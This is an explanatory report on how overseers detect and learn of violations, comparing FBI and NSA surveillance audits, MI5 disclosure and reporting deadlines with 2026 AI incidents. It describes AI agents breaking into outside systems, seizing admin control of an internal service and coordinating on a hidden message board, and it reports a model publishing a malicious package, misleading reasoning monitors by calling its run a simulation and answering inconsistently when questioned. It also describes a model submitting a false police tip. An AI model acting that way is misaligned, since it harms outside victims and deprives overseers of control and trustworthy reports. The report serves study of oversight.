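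Sometimes a judge could tell that a report was wrong without seeing any records. From 2018 the FBI needed the court's permission before reading the results of certain searches for evidence of crime. It never asked, although the Justice Department reported several cases in which it should have. When the department then reported that in three months the FBI had run no searches about Americans solely for evidence of crime, the court replied that this "strains credulity", but it had no way to work out the right number.

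A 2024 law produced better figures by requiring the Justice Department to audit, within 180 days, every query that the FBI labelled as concerning an American. Between April 2024 and April 2025, the auditors reviewed about 9,089 of these queries and found 127 violations. Three FBI field offices reported four more themselves, so self-reports made up about 3 per cent of the known violations.

The small number of self-reports is not evidence that FBI staff were hiding violations. Of the 68 queries that failed the standard itself, 37 did so only because someone mistyped a search term, and another 13 because someone left out a setting that would have narrowed the search. An employee who mistypes a phone number may never realise it. The auditors also start reviewing each week's queries the following week, which gives staff little time to report first. But an overseer who relied on self-reporting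 would have known about only four of the 131 violations.

### Queries the auditors could not see

Auditors review every query that FBI staff label as being about Americans, but only a sample of those labeled as being about foreigners. The audit's coverage of queries about Americans therefore depends on how staff label them.

| FBI queries, April 2024 to April 2025 | Number audited | Violations found |
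|---|---|---|
| Labelled as concerning Americans | All, about 9,089 | 127 |
| Labelled as concerning foreigners, random sample across the FBI | 498 | 4 |
| Labelled as concerning foreigners, from 18 field offices and one headquarters division | 10,667 | 149 |
| Made with an unrecorded filter tool | None | Unknown |

Sixty-six of the queries in the two samples, or about 0.6 per cent, concerned Americans but had not been labelled that way. One employee following outdated guidance accounted for 37 of them. The problem was much larger in 2021, when the auditors found more than 60,000 wrongly labelled queries. In over 90 per cent of that year's labelling errors, staff had failed to mark a query as concerning an American. Nobody knows how many such errors remain among the queries that auditors haven't sampled.

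Official compliance rates have the same limitation. ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) reports 98.9 per cent compliance, but only for queries that the FBI identified as concerning Americans and the Justice Department then reviewed.

The auditors also depend on the FBI for their data, because they have no independent access to its search systems and work from logs that it sends them each week. The inspector general's staff relied on the auditors' findings and did not examine individual queries. The court and Congress rely largely on what the Justice Department reports to them. If a search is missing from the FBI's logs, the auditors, the inspector general, the court and Congress can therefore all miss it.

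This happened with the FBI's "advanced filter function", which let staff pick a person from a list of those in contact with a surveillance target and read that person's messages. The FBI's system did not record these choices as queries. The department's lawyers sometimes watch FBI staff use the system during visits and training sessions, and have found several problematic features that way, apparently including this one. They judged that most of the searches would probably have met the legal standard, because the filter only narrowed the results of an earlier query, but they could not check this without records.

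Just Security's *Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the official totals of FBI queries about Americans, 5,518 for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025, are therefore wrong and the real totals are unknown. The inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be running improper queries on the scale of a few years earlier. Both can be right, because the recorded queries improved a great deal and there is no reason to think that the unrecorded ones were as bad as the batch jobs of 2020.

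### What happened to the FBI's internal auditors

The FBI also had its own auditors. In August 2020 Attorney General William Barr authorised the bureau to set up an Office of Internal Auditing, led by an assistant director, to check how it used its surveillance powers. The office's first audit of queries sampled 2,159 from the year to March 2021 and found that only 82 per cent met the standard. Its second sampled 558 from July 2021 to March 2022 and found that 96 per cent did.

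The first audit found a higher failure rate than the Justice Department's own reviews, which put it at about 9.4 per cent in 2021. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and the FBI's auditors also looked at data from individual wiretaps and searches. Justice Department staff also thought the new office understood the standard better by its second audit. Even so, the internal auditors do not seem to have been lenient with their colleagues.

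In May 2025 The Independent, citing *The New York Times*, reported that the FBI had closed the office and moved its duties to the Inspection Division, which handles internal affairs. The inspector general's October report describes a less drastic change. The FBI told the office's staff in March that they would join the Inspection Division and that it would abolish the assistant director's post. The assistant director resigned in April, and an acting section chief took over. The audits continued, and staff said their mission had not changed. The Justice Department had not yet approved the reorganisation when the inspector general reported.

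The office kept its work but lost its independent standing and its senior leader. Its national security unit was already short of staff, with three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacant posts, and the contract that supplied the contractors was due to end in 2026. The inspector general could not yet judge the effect of the change. The report recommended that the Justice Department keep auditing every query labelled as concerning an American even after its legal duty to do so ended in April 2026. The FBI replied that it would continue to work with the department on these reviews.

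Internal auditors know the systems well and can correct mistakes within days, but the organisation they audit controls their budget, staffing and place in the hierarchy. The Justice Department's lawyers are somewhat more independent because the FBI's leaders cannot reorganise them, although the lawyers and the FBI's leaders all answer to the Attorney General.

### Staff who spied on their partners

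Most of the FBI's violations were mistakes, and people usually don't try to hide mistakes, but someone who misuses surveillance on purpose has good reason to hide it. In a September 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, wrote that investigators had substantiated twelve cases since the start of 2003 in which staff intentionally misused the agency's surveillance. Many of the cases involved the staff members' partners or former partners.

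The cases came to light in different ways. On his first day with access to the collection system, one man searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, an American. An audit found the searches four days later. Another man listened to calls on nine phone numbers belonging to foreign women from about 1998 to 2003. He was caught because one of the women, who worked for the US government and was in a relationship with him, suspected that he was listening and told a colleague.

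Other employees confessed. One woman told NSA security staff that she had put a foreign phone number under surveillance after finding it in her husband's mobile phone and suspecting an affair. In 2011, a man who was about to take the polygraph test that the NSA gives staff with security clearances admitted that he had looked up his girlfriend's phone number in 2004, a search that nobody had noticed.

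The twelve cases in the letter could include only people who had been caught or had confessed. Twelve in a decade is very few for an agency with tens of thousands of employees, and deliberate abuse may be rare, but the count would also miss an employee whose partner suspected nothing and who kept quiet during the polygraph. The man with the nine phone numbers went on for about five years, and he was stopped because a victim became suspicious, not because of an audit.

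Someone who means to break a rule can also falsify the records that auditors use. The FBI found that one employee had labelled a query about an American as being about a foreigner to avoid having to write a justification for reading the results. The bureau treated this as negligence, which it found in only six of the more than 800 cases it decided between June 2023 and November 2024. FBI witnesses said that only one employee had been referred for investigation of suspected intentional or reckless misconduct, over searches relating to members of media organisations.

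### How Anthropic found its test intrusions

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability from Irregular, a security company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open without either of them knowing.

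Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a timeline. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own 141,006 test runs and stopped all cybersecurity testing. It identified the three intrusions on 24 July, the earliest of which dated from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

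Nobody had raised the alarm before the July review. One model stopped during its run after it identified its target as real, but Anthropic learned of this only from the review. The company acknowledged that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and Irregular could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Another model had published a malicious software package on a public repository, and the package ran on 15 real systems. The repository's security software removed it automatically, but apparently nobody traced it to Anthropic.

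Anthropic described its review as proactive and urged other developers to conduct similar reviews. Casar (2026), a congressman from Texas, and 21 colleagues in Congress questioned this account in a letter to the company on 10 August. They asked whether it had learned of the intrusions only because of OpenAI's disclosure, why Irregular had not detected them, and on what basis it could say that no comparable incident remained undiscovered.

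Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and said nothing in it suggested that the company's "own systems would ever have caught these incidents". Anthropic had not fully explained what period and which types of test the 141,006 runs covered, or confirmed that the three incidents were the only ones. It also had not said whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July.

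Both sides have a point. Anthropic went looking without any legal obligation, and it reported what it found within a week. But the speed of the search also supports Casar's criticism. The company found all three intrusions within about a day of starting, so the evidence cannot have been very hard to find. Anthropic lacked a reason to look until a competitor's disclosure gave it one. The Justice Department's auditors needed no such prompt, because the 2024 law required them to check every query labelled as concerning an American.

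Casar had also asked about other incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known intrusions again and no others of similar or greater severity.

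The company also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three original intrusions. Those that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But the monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. FBI labels have the same flaw, since both checks start from a description supplied by whoever is being checked.

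A developer can't rely on a model to admit to an incident when asked afterwards. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the package, sometimes acknowledged possible harm when Anthropic questioned it, but its answers were inconsistent. It admitted harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

### Estimating what nobody found

The overlap between two separate reviews of the same period can give a rough estimate of how many incidents an organisation has missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch and check what share is marked.

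Suppose two teams search a company's records for the same year without seeing each other's results. The first finds 40 incidents and the second finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The second team has therefore found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 per cent. If it was just as good at finding all the other incidents, its 30 must be about 30 per cent of the total, so the total is about 100. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

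estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, which leaves about 42 that neither team saw. These numbers are invented, but real ones would also give only an approximate result. Chance alone could easily have produced an overlap of 8, which would give an estimated total of 150, or an overlap of 16, which would give 75.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes the teams miss different things. If another 50 incidents had left no trace in the logs, both teams would miss all of them and the formula would still give 100. The true total would be 150, with 92 unseen instead of 42.

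The estimate also goes wrong if some incidents are merely harder to spot. Imagine 200 incidents, of which 50 are blatant and 150 are subtle. The first team finds 30 blatant and 10 subtle incidents, and the second finds 20 blatant and 10 subtle. By chance, about 12 blatant incidents would appear on both lists, and probably at most one subtle incident. The teams would report almost the same figures as before, and the formula would again give about 100, half the true number.

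In both examples the teams are good at finding the same incidents, so their findings overlap too much and the estimate is too low. This is likely in practice, because reviewers tend to use the same logs, search for the same warning signs and have similar training. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. If the teams divide the work between them, however, they will find few of the same incidents and the formula will give too high a total.

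The FBI briefly came close to the right arrangement after April 2024, when both the Justice Department and the bureau's internal auditors reviewed every query labelled as concerning an American. But the inspector general decided that comparing their results was not practical. The internal auditors also checked for breaches of FBI policy, and they kept their findings in a constantly changing spreadsheet. The two groups shared information, so it was often hard to tell who had found a violation first. Any comparison would also have missed searches made with the filter tool, because neither group had a record of them.

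The inspector general thought this double review might waste effort and recommended that the FBI's auditors concentrate on complementing the Justice Department's work. That would save time, but it would remove the overlap needed for an estimate. Having both groups review the same small random sample, without seeing each other's results, would preserve that overlap with little extra work.

Anthropic's searches show how misleading the formula can be when the reviews are not independent. The first search found three intrusions, and the last found the same three plus one more. The formula gives (3 × 4) ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean nothing remains to be found. But the same company ran both searches, it knew about all four intrusions before the last search began, and it could search only the transcripts it held. Those transcripts evidently did not include at least one other incident. According to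 Casar's first letter, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed in August that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of the institute's own tests.

METR's investigation is more independent. Anthropic agreed to give it wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information with it. But if METR works mainly from the same transcripts, it may miss some of the same things Anthropic missed. Network logs from the test environments, which Casar asked about in September, would be a better second source if anyone kept them. They can record an outside connection even when a transcript is missing or the model has described the connection as part of a simulation.

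## How long disclosure takes

An organisation can take months to tell anyone about a violation it has found. Whether its disclosure looks prompt or slow also depends on which event the delay is measured from. OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face intrusion one day after linking it to its own models, but about eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents on the internet without permission.

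### Where the time goes

An incident can have up to six dates: when it happens, when someone in the organisation notices it, when someone with the authority to act recognises that it matters, and when the organisation tells its overseer, tells the people affected and publishes an account. The last three do not always happen in that order, and some may never happen.

The detection lag is the time from an event to the organisation noticing it. The reporting lag is the time from noticing the event to telling the overseer. It does not distinguish between cases where staff may have seen something but nobody grasped what it meant and cases where the organisation understood the problem but had not yet reported it.

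Suppose an analyst runs an unapproved search on 1 March and an auditor marks it in the log on 1 April. On 1 June a lawyer realises that hundreds of analysts have been making the same mistake, and the agency notifies the court on 10 June. The detection lag, from the search to the audit, is 31 days, and the reporting lag, from the audit to the notice, is 70. But if the agency counts from 1 June, it can truthfully say it reported within nine days.

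### The NSA's prohibited searches

For some years the NSA's upstream collection from internet cables picked up messages that merely mentioned a target's email address, along with whole bundles of messages if any one message in the bundle qualified. The database could therefore contain private messages of Americans with no connection to any target. In 2011 the surveillance court ruled that the NSA's rules for handling such bundles were deficient, and the government tightened them. Among other changes, it banned analysts from searching upstream data with the identifiers of known Americans.

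Analysts ran these queries anyway. Most of the chronology comes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017). The NSA's inspector general examined queries from the first three months of 2015. The inquiry covered only some of the systems that held upstream data, and only the identifiers of Americans who were themselves targets under other sections of the law, but it still found improper queries. The NSA's compliance office separately reviewed April to December 2015 and April to July 2016, and the inspector general began a follow-up study of the first quarter of 2016.

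The court had already heard about some of the errors. Paul Morris, the NSA's deputy general counsel for operations, told senators in June 2017 that he believed the agency had made its first report in 2015. But the court did not know how common the queries were. Wheeler's *NSA's Unsatisfying Response to Rosemary Collyer's "Lack of Candor" Accusations* (emptywheel, 2017) put the delay in telling the court this at ten months, which would date the inspector general's first findings to about the start of 2016, and traced the underlying problem back to at least 2013.

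In late September 2016 the government asked the court to approve its annual certifications, and the court had until 26 October to decide. Judge Rosemary Collyer held a hearing on 4 October, partly to discuss compliance problems, but the government did not disclose the internal reviews there. On 24 October it told the court orally about significant violations. It filed a written notice two days later, on the last day for a decision. By then, preliminary results suggested that the problem was widespread in every period under review.

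At a second hearing that day, Collyer attributed the earlier silence to an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA. She called the matter "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue", referring to the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

Morris told the senators that he read her remark as frustration. He said that at the first hearing, "we did not know the full scope and scale of the problem". By his account, the NSA had described where its investigations stood at the time, the inspector general had finished a follow-up review two or three weeks later, and the agency had reported as soon as it saw that the problem was larger than it had thought.

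This doesn't really answer Collyer's complaint that the NSA failed to mention the reviews, because an agency can mention an unfinished review without knowing its result. Wheeler also noticed that the government told the court on 3 January 2017 that the inspector general's follow-up was still going on. Morris may have meant the preliminary results, which the October notice described, but in that case the NSA hadn't needed a finished review to report.

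The government took far longer to establish the full scope. Its January notice blamed mainly human error and acknowledged that the reviews had left out every system not connected to the NSA's query audit system. On 27 January the government told Collyer that the agency could not answer her questions by her already extended deadline at the end of the month. In mid-March the NSA still had not quite finished identifying all the systems that stored upstream data and all the tools that could search it.

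The NSA lost little during the delay, because the law kept the previous year's certifications in force until the court decided. Collyer approved new ones in April 2017, after the agency had given up collecting messages that only mentioned a target. The government published her opinion in May.

### MI5's data storage

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, took longer to disclose its violations. It kept material from surveillance under warrant in a computer environment where it did not properly control copying or make sure staff deleted the material on time. The law allows a minister to issue a warrant only if satisfactory arrangements exist for limiting copies and destroying what MI5 no longer needs.

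MI5 told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Lord Justice Fulford, about the problem on 27 February 2019. In a decision of 5 April, he concluded that MI5 had understood some of the main risks by January 2018, if not earlier, and that they were clear enough by that date for MI5 to have told him. By that measure, MI5 told him about 13 months late. The Home Secretary, Sajid Javid, informed Parliament in a short written statement on 9 May, ten weeks after MI5 told the Commissioner.

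In a 2023 ruling on a case brought by the campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal traced serious failings back to late 2014 and faulted MI5's leaders for not dealing with them. Counted from then, the reporting lag was more than four years. Throughout that time, ministers, and later also the Commissioner's judges, approved warrants on the assumption that the safeguards worked.

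The gap between 13 months and four years exists because it is hard to say when an organisation knows something. Technical staff can know that old files are piling up, and lawyers can know that the law requires deletion, without anyone connecting the two facts. Fulford asked when MI5's understanding was good enough to report, which gives a later date than asking when its leaders should have started to worry. An agency choosing its own date has a reason to prefer the later one, because it makes the delay look shorter.

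### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI first noticed the problem soon after it began. According to its technical report, published on 26 August 2026, agents in training runs started leaving one another notes in a shared internal software service in mid-May, turning it into an improvised message board. By 26 May, some had also reached the internet in ways the company had not allowed. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and instances of the unauthorized internet access.

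On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and using the message board. The on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared service had failed and another alert had been raised, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

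OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know of the message board or see the significance of the agents' communication. Its own responders had identified the board on 27 June, eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May, but the information did not reach the people deciding whether testing could safely resume.

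Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated these episodes as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The signals were probably harder to recognize at the time. ExploitGym asks models to break into software, so responders may have thought it normal for agents taking the test to behave like intruders.

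By 8 July agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's internal systems prompted an investigation. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of its own incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the likely connection that day and published a statement on 21 July.

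OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. Most of the delay came between the late-May sighting and 20 July. During those weeks, the company had the relevant facts but had not connected them. The intrusion took place in the same period.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reported that the model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade actions such as logging in or entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

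Anthropic discovered the false homicide tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police on 7 October. It also told them that it would publish a report two days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Detection took up almost nine-tenths of the full 81-day delay.

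The other nine days are harder to judge. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unwanted behaviour, some of it on federal, state and local government websites. The company notified each agency involved, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal. Sorting through the other cases may explain part of the wait. But the police did not need the whole report to discard one false tip, and a short message on 28 September would have been enough. Luckily, the department's system had marked the tip as spam and it never reached a detective.

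### The intervals compared

The table sets out the four cases. It dates recognition at the NSA to the inspector general's findings of about January 2016, and at the other agency to January 2018, the date Fulford gave. The NSA disputes its date and puts recognition in October 2016.

| Interval | NSA queries | MI5 storage | Hugging Face intrusion | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | About 9 to 12 months, for the queries of early 2015 | Unclear | Days, for the first forbidden internet access | 72 days |
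| Detection to recognition | Unclear: Wheeler traces the problem to 2013 | Up to about 3 years, counting from late 2014 | About 8 weeks | None apparent |
| Recognition to overseer | About 10 months | About 13 months | Unclear: OpenAI told the EU's AI Office | No regulator had to be told; White House briefed within 11 days |
| Recognition to notice of those affected | No individual notice known | No individual notice known | Same day for Hugging Face | 9 days |
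| Recognition to publication | About 16 months | About 16 months | 1 day for the first statement, 37 for the full report | 11 days |

The companies published far sooner than the agencies, which isn't surprising, since much of the agencies' work is classified. They also notified the victims they had identified, which surveillance agencies almost never do. The companies' longest delays came before anyone had recognised the problem. Anthropic's three test intrusions were also detected slowly and then disclosed quickly.

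### What the legal deadlines cover

Nearly all the legal deadlines start after the stage at which the companies lost most of their time.

| Rule | What starts the period | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| US surveillance court, Rule 13 | The government discovers the violation | "Immediately" |
| Britain, code of practice on interception | Internal processes establish that a relevant error has occurred | As soon as reasonably practicable, and at most ten working days |
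| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer learns of an incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not specified | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

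Most of the AI incidents of 2026 fell outside these laws' definitions. If the deadlines had applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had to report it by 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU Code and 4 August in California. OpenAI made a public statement on 21 July, before all three dates. By this measure it did nearly everything right, but the measure excludes the eight weeks before 20 July.

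The result is similar for the police tip. Anthropic found it on 28 September, so California's period would have ended on 13 October, after the company had already published. New York's would have ended on 1 October. If Anthropic had also told the police that day, it would have saved six of the 81 days.

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery does not limit how long a violation can go undetected, and may even reward slow detection. A developer that reads its logs once a year and reports the next morning complies with every rule in the table, while one that reads them daily will face many more deadlines and has more chances to miss one. The law on FBI queries avoids this problem by giving the Justice Department 180 days from the query itself to audit it, whether or not anyone suspects a violation. An equivalent rule for AI developers would set a time limit for reviewing the records of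 risky tests.

A deadline can cover some of the time before a company recognizes an incident, but how much depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. Neither California's law nor New York's specifies whether an engineer's observation is enough. OpenAI could argue that it discovered the problem on 20 July, when investigators linked the two companies' findings. A regulator might date the discovery to 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, or to late May. New York's lower threshold helps cover the time before recognition, because a company can have the relevant facts before its managers draw the conclusion. The British code, by contrast, starts the period only when the authority's own processes have established the error, although the Commissioner can review those processes.

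If the law had required OpenAI to report forbidden internet access, and if the team's late-May observation had started the reporting period, the report would have been due by about 10 June even under California's 15-day deadline, a month before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A regulator might not have acted on the report, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents were doing and send it to a person outside the team, which is the step that failed.

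Companies can also shorten this interval themselves. OpenAI is drafting rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and how urgently. This behaviour includes attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which its team saw in May. The company also plans to decide in advance who can pause or end a test.

The AI deadlines don't cover notice to victims or publication. California, New York and the EU all require developers to report to a public authority, but none of their AI incident rules requires a developer to notify an organisation harmed by its model. Other laws may require this, for instance if personal data has leaked. Anthropic could have reported to a state office on time and still left the Philadelphia police with a false tip in their files.

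### Early and partial, or late and complete

If the deadline is short, the overseer will often receive an incomplete or partly wrong account. The NSA relied on this point in its reply to Collyer, since an agency that reports a problem before knowing its scope may mislead the court about how large it is.

Her case is still a good argument for reporting early. The notice of 26 October was badly incomplete, but it gave her enough information to postpone her decision. If the NSA had waited until it knew the full scope, she would have heard about the violations in the spring of 2017 at the earliest. By then she would have had to rule on the certifications without knowing how widely analysts had ignored a safeguard the court had relied on when it approved the programme.

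OpenAI's statement of 21 July had an even clearer benefit, because it prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. OpenAI (2026) labelled its findings preliminary and published them mainly so that others could defend themselves. If OpenAI had waited until its full report of 26 August, Anthropic might have gone on testing for another five weeks with an internet connection it did not know about.

Early reports can also be wrong or incomplete, as the same statement shows. It described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", and a week later OpenAI explained that the model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. The later update added that agents had used accounts on four other services. These are ordinary corrections. A more serious problem was that the July statement credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the earlier warnings.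 The company's responders had dealt with the June alert and the July takeover only weeks before. The people who wrote the statement may not have known about the May sighting, or may not yet have seen the connection, but readers did not learn until August that the company could have acted sooner.

Rushing to disclose can also weaken the search for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the method of the company's first scan, which missed the January intrusion, partly to its wish to disclose quickly. Anthropic had at least presented its July account as its current understanding and promised to update it.

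The NSA's first reports on the prohibited queries, in about 2015 by Morris's account, were also early and partial. They seem to have done harm, because they let the court think it knew about the problem when it had seen only a small part of it. The agency needed to tell the court that it was still counting the queries. An early report is much safer if the organisation states which records it has checked, which it has not, and when it expects to know more.

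Several existing rules provide for disclosure in stages, as the surveillance court's preliminary and final notices do. Under the British interception code, an authority that cannot establish the facts in time sends an initial notification with an estimate of when the full report will follow. The EU Code calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

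California's law is weaker. It allows developers to amend a report when they learn more but does not require them to. The state's form must have a space for the date of the incident, but the law does not require one for the date staff first noticed anything. A developer in OpenAI's position could therefore have filed something like the July statement without mentioning May.

Overseers have started to ask for the missing date. In his September letter, Casar again pressed Anthropic on what anyone had noticed before its review began, citing OpenAI's admission about the late-May sighting.

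## Reports that misdescribe the system

An agency can notify its overseer promptly and still describe its own system wrongly. In January 2009 the surveillance court learned that for more than two years the NSA had given it a false account of how the agency searched Americans' phone records. The people who wrote the account seem to have believed it.

A misdescription is a false account of a system or event, given by people who may believe it. In concealment, someone knows the truth and deliberately keeps it from the overseer. Suppose a company sends a regulator a letter saying that its filter screens every conversation, but engineers have exempted one group of users. If the engineers never told the staff who wrote the letter, the company has misdescribed its system. If those staff knew about the exemption and left it out on purpose, they have concealed it. The letter might be identical in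 both cases, so the regulator can only tell them apart by finding out who knew what, and when.

### The alert list

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first approved the bulk collection of phone records on 24 May 2006. Judge Walton explained why in the court's *Order* (2009), issued on 2 March. Nearly all the records concerned people who were not under investigation, which would ordinarily have been enough for a judge to refuse. The court approved the collection because the government said under oath that the programme was vital and offered strict limits on access.

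The most important limit was a legal standard called reasonable, articulable suspicion. Before the NSA could search the records for a phone number, it needed facts that would lead a reasonable person to suspect a link between the number and one of the terrorist groups named in the order. The analyst had to be able to state those facts, so a hunch was not enough. If an American used the number, the suspicion could not rest solely on speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects, and the NSA's lawyers had to review the basis for it.

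Analysts mainly used the records for contact chaining. They started with a suspect number, found the numbers it had been in contact with, and then looked at the contacts of those numbers, up to three steps from the suspect number. At an earlier stage, the NSA also automatically compared each day's incoming records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism staff. The system alerted the staff if, for example, a foreign number on the list had been in contact with an American one.

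The NSA told the court that every foreign number on the alert list had met the standard. In fact, on 15 January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, about 11 per cent, had met it.

A match with an approved number could start contact chaining automatically, but staff had to decide whether a match with any other number met the standard before anyone used it for chaining. The NSA found that none of the 275 reports it had sent to the FBI and other agencies came from a chain that began with an unapproved number. The harm was therefore probably limited, but the daily comparison was itself a search of the records, and the NSA ran it with almost 16,000 numbers it had no permission to use.

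### How the false account reached the court

The government explained the problem in the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), which came with a declaration by the NSA's director, Keith Alexander. He attributed the problem to the phrase "archived data". The court had allowed access to the archived data only for approved numbers. At the NSA, the phrase normally meant records already stored in the database that analysts use, not records still arriving. The staff who designed the alert list therefore believed that limit did not apply to it.

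On 25 May 2006, the day after the court's order, they sent draft procedures to the NSA's lawyers. A careful reader could have seen from the draft that the list would contain both approved and unapproved numbers. A lawyer agreed to the draft that day, after adding a reminder that analysts had to meet the standard before they accessed the archived data.

In August a different NSA lawyer drafted the agency's first report to the court. The lawyer apparently thought the alert list worked like a similar list in another programme, and wrote that a foreign number that failed the standard was "not placed on the alert list". The lawyer sent the draft to colleagues on a Saturday and asked them to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true".

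The main operational reviewer knew that the list had a second part, which the draft did not mention. But the reviewer thought the description was legally correct, because no unapproved number could start a chain and because the lawyers had approved the procedures and written the draft. The lawyers relied on the operational staff for the facts, and the operational staff relied on the lawyers for the law. Neither side realised that they disagreed about what the words meant. The report went to the court on 18 August, and similar wording appeared in every later report until December 2008.

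Even the reported size of the alert list came from a separate table, which recorded which numbers the NSA had assessed. The first report gave the size as 3,980 numbers and the December 2008 report gave it as 27,090, but both figures covered only the numbers marked as approved in that table. The court had been reading a roughly accurate description of the table, labeled as the alert list.

The mistake came to light on 9 January 2009, when Justice Department lawyers asked about the alert list at an NSA briefing. An NSA representative described how the list worked, the lawyers suspected that the reports to the court were wrong, and the department notified the court six days later. Department staff had attended at least eight earlier oversight sessions, but there is no sign that anyone raised the matter at them.

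Alexander added that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system. Walton wrote that the NSA's reading of "archived data" "strains credulity", because the NSA itself decided when and where to archive the records and so could have avoided the standard whenever it liked. But he took Alexander's admission seriously, reasoning that if nobody understood the whole system, nobody inside or outside the agency could say with adequate certainty whether the NSA was obeying the rules. He barred analysts from routine access to the records while the agency investigated.

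The NSA checked 248 sub-components of the system against 93 requirements. The review, NSA (2009), found nine new areas of concern and attributed the problems to "a basic lack of shared understanding" among operational, technical, legal and oversight staff. The compliance office had never audited one database of call records because it did not know the database existed. Later sample audits found no improper searches there. A separate tool combined the court-regulated phone records with data from the NSA's foreign collection without showing which was which, so some analysts searched the phone records without realising it.

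Staff first tried to fix the problem around 20 January by replacing the alert list with the numbers marked as approved in the other table. But about 600 of those were American numbers that the agency's lawyers had never reviewed. The NSA shut the process down on 24 January.

### Estimating the purely domestic messages

The second case concerns the NSA's upstream collection, which took in a whole bundle of messages if any one of them mentioned a target. On 2 May 2011 the government sent the court a letter, which it called a "clarification", disclosing for the first time that the equipment collected whole "transactions". A transaction is a set of data packets that a device on the internet can read as one unit. It may contain a single message or many, as when an email service sends a user a page showing several messages at once.

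The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had been approving Section 702 collection since 2008 on the understanding that the NSA took separate messages to, from or about a target, and would collect messages sent entirely within the United States only in "theoretically possible" cases. Judge John Bates wanted to know how many of these domestic messages the NSA was collecting. There were too many transactions to read them all, so agency staff examined a random sample by hand. Bates set out the results in the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2011).

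The NSA had collected about 13.25 million transactions in the first half of 2011, and the sample contained 50,440 of them. Each transaction in the sample therefore stood for about 263 in the whole collection. Staff found 5,081 bundles, ten of which included at least one purely domestic message. Scaling up gives a central estimate for the six months:

10 × 263 = 2,630 bundles

An estimate based on only ten cases could easily be far off, so the NSA gave a range of 996 to 4,965. Doubling that to cover a year gives roughly 2,000 to 10,000 bundles.

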